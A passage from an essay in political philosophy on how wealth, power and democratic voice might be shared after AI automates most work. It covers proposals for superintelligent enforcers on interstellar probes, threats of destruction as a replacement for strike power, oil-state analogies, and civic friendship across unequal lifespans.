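*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses that last condition with an idea from the AI Futures Project's supplement. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard, which would stay powerful enough to stop anyone in the new colony from seizing other people's property, creating suffering on a vast scale or endangering the universe. The guard would have to act locally, because news of a crime might take millions of years to reach a distant galaxy.

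Such a guard would protect Joseph's moon as firmly as Vera's galaxies, but it would also make an unfair first division almost impossible to undo. Forethought admits that this could lock in a bad code, and suggests that everyone could vote to change the rules and that the guards might collect taxes. It would probably oppose its own plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. The order of decisions matters a great deal, because strict enforcement would make Joseph more secure than anyone is today if it followed an equal division of claims, but would make his disadvantage permanent if the rich had already bought up the claims.

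All of this assumes that property titles will still be honored, which Mowshowitz thinks unlikely. *On Owning Galaxies* likewise ridicules the idea that people will trade AI company shares for galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination.

A sufficientarian can reasonably reply that people do not have enough if somebody else can take what they have next year. But a sufficientarian who counts security as part of having enough must then ask who holds power over Joseph, and so comes close to relational egalitarianism, which starts from that question.

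### Whether democracy would outlast the need for workers

People who live on a dividend can usually defend it by voting. An old argument holds that they have the vote only because the rich needed their work. In Alexander's version, a powerful country needs a strong economy, which depends on educated people who can move about and think for themselves. Once such people have enough power, they demand democracy, and then a share of the wealth. China has tried hard to grow rich without giving in to these demands and, in Alexander's view, has not quite managed it. Trammell and Patel cite a similar account by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could easily organise.

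If that is why democracy spread, full automation removes the cause, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs has no effect. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

Trammell and Patel think it hopeless to keep workers indispensable by steering technology. They reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, and that advanced AI may let many more people do great damage, for example by engineering a virus. It would be illegal for a worker to threaten to release one unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year, but they regard this as a political fact that politics could change. They compare the situation to fitness, which people once got from physical work and, when that work disappeared, began to get from the gym rather than by going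 back to the fields. In the same way, a society might deliberately maintain a spread of power that used to be a by-product of employment.

This reply faces several objections. Trammell and Patel concede that a ruler with a robotic army could suppress revolts far more easily, because the army would not need popular support. Governments also have strong reasons to take destructive power away from private citizens. In AI 2040, the great powers confine AI-driven industry to closely watched zones, partly so that nobody can build a biological weapon. Measures that keep Joseph safe from his neighbours would also remove the threat that was supposed to protect his dividend.

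A threat of destruction also works differently from a strike. A strike can last a day, mainly hurts the employer, and needs many workers to succeed, so it roughly reflects how many people feel wronged. A virus kills people at random, and one reckless person can release it. This kind of power would go to whoever was most willing to use it, and that person might want something most people hate. Trammell and Patel hope for a power "not enough to bring the world to its knees" but able to win a say, though they give no example of one.

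Long lives also make such threats less believable. If Joseph joined a violent revolt at sixty, he would risk losing about 25 years of life without the treatment and 125 with it. Vera could cut his dividend a lot before he thought a fight worthwhile, particularly if she was also paying for the repeat treatments that kept him alive.

Elsewhere in the same essay they give a stronger answer, that only redistributing capital itself would keep real power widely spread. If Joseph and his neighbours owned machines that the economy needed and could vote on how to use them, they could withhold the machines as workers once withheld labour. Their shares would need to carry real votes, unlike those that Anthropic plans to sell to the public.

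Oil states are the closest thing to a test, since much of their income does not depend on their citizens' work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little say in government. Together, these cases suggest that the institutions in place when the money arrives matter more than the money, and that people can have plenty for decades without gaining power. A country that kept its elections through the transition might keep them afterwards. But oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials, so they are weak evidence about a government that could replace those too.

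### Fellow citizens with different lifespans

Secure voters could still lose the will to share, and Blake fears that unequal lifespans would weaken it. Blake draws on John Rawls's idea of civic friendship, in which citizens listen to one another and give weight to other people's interests even when this goes against their own. Without civic friendship, politics is only a contest of strength. Blake treats it as a skill that people practise when they vote and argue together. It also depends on a sense that their lives follow a similar course, as when Scrooge's nephew in *A Christmas Carol* praises Christmas as a time when people see others as "fellow-passengers to the grave".

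In the AI 2040 case the treatment presumably reaches everyone, so wealth would not create the gap in lifespans that worries Blake. Some people would still turn the treatment down, and a woman who chose to die at 85 might find that her 150-year-old neighbours no longer understood her. But she would have chosen her shorter life, and they would have less reason to think her inferior than if she had been unable to afford the treatment.

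Abundance might even bring rich and poor closer together. An owner who does not work and a neighbour who lives on a dividend probably spend their days more alike than an heiress and a man who packs boxes. They would still lose something in common, because Blake lists choosing a profession among the experiences that people share, and most people no longer have that experience when 8% have jobs.

Age could divide them instead. Alexander imagines a society a thousand years after AI transforms the economy, with eight billion people who were alive at the start and 92 billion born since. If everyone receives $50,000 a year and the older group has invested part of it for centuries, the largest gap may be between generations, and today's poor would be in the richer one. A gap also opens at ordinary returns. A person who saves $25,000 a year at 3% has about $4.1 million after sixty years, when the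 girl born that year has nothing. Everyone her age would start far behind everyone Joseph's age, and she could not take their place by outliving them, because the old would not die. Blake also points out that when lifespans vary, a person's age no longer shows how long they have left or what they have lived through, so each group would find it harder to imagine the other's life.

Alexander and Blake disagree most over whether it is harmful for the rich to live far from everyone else. In one of Alexander's milder futures, the plutocrats live together on their own luxurious planet, while everyone else lives among people with similar incomes. By the year 10,000 the average person has never met anyone much richer or poorer. Alexander regards this as benign because nobody has a wealthy neighbour to envy or obey. On Blake's account, the separation would end the practice that keeps people just towards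 one another. Losing that practice does little harm if the planets are independent. But if they share a code that every guard enforces, and all of them vote on changing it, the owners of most of the galaxy would be making rules for people they had never met.
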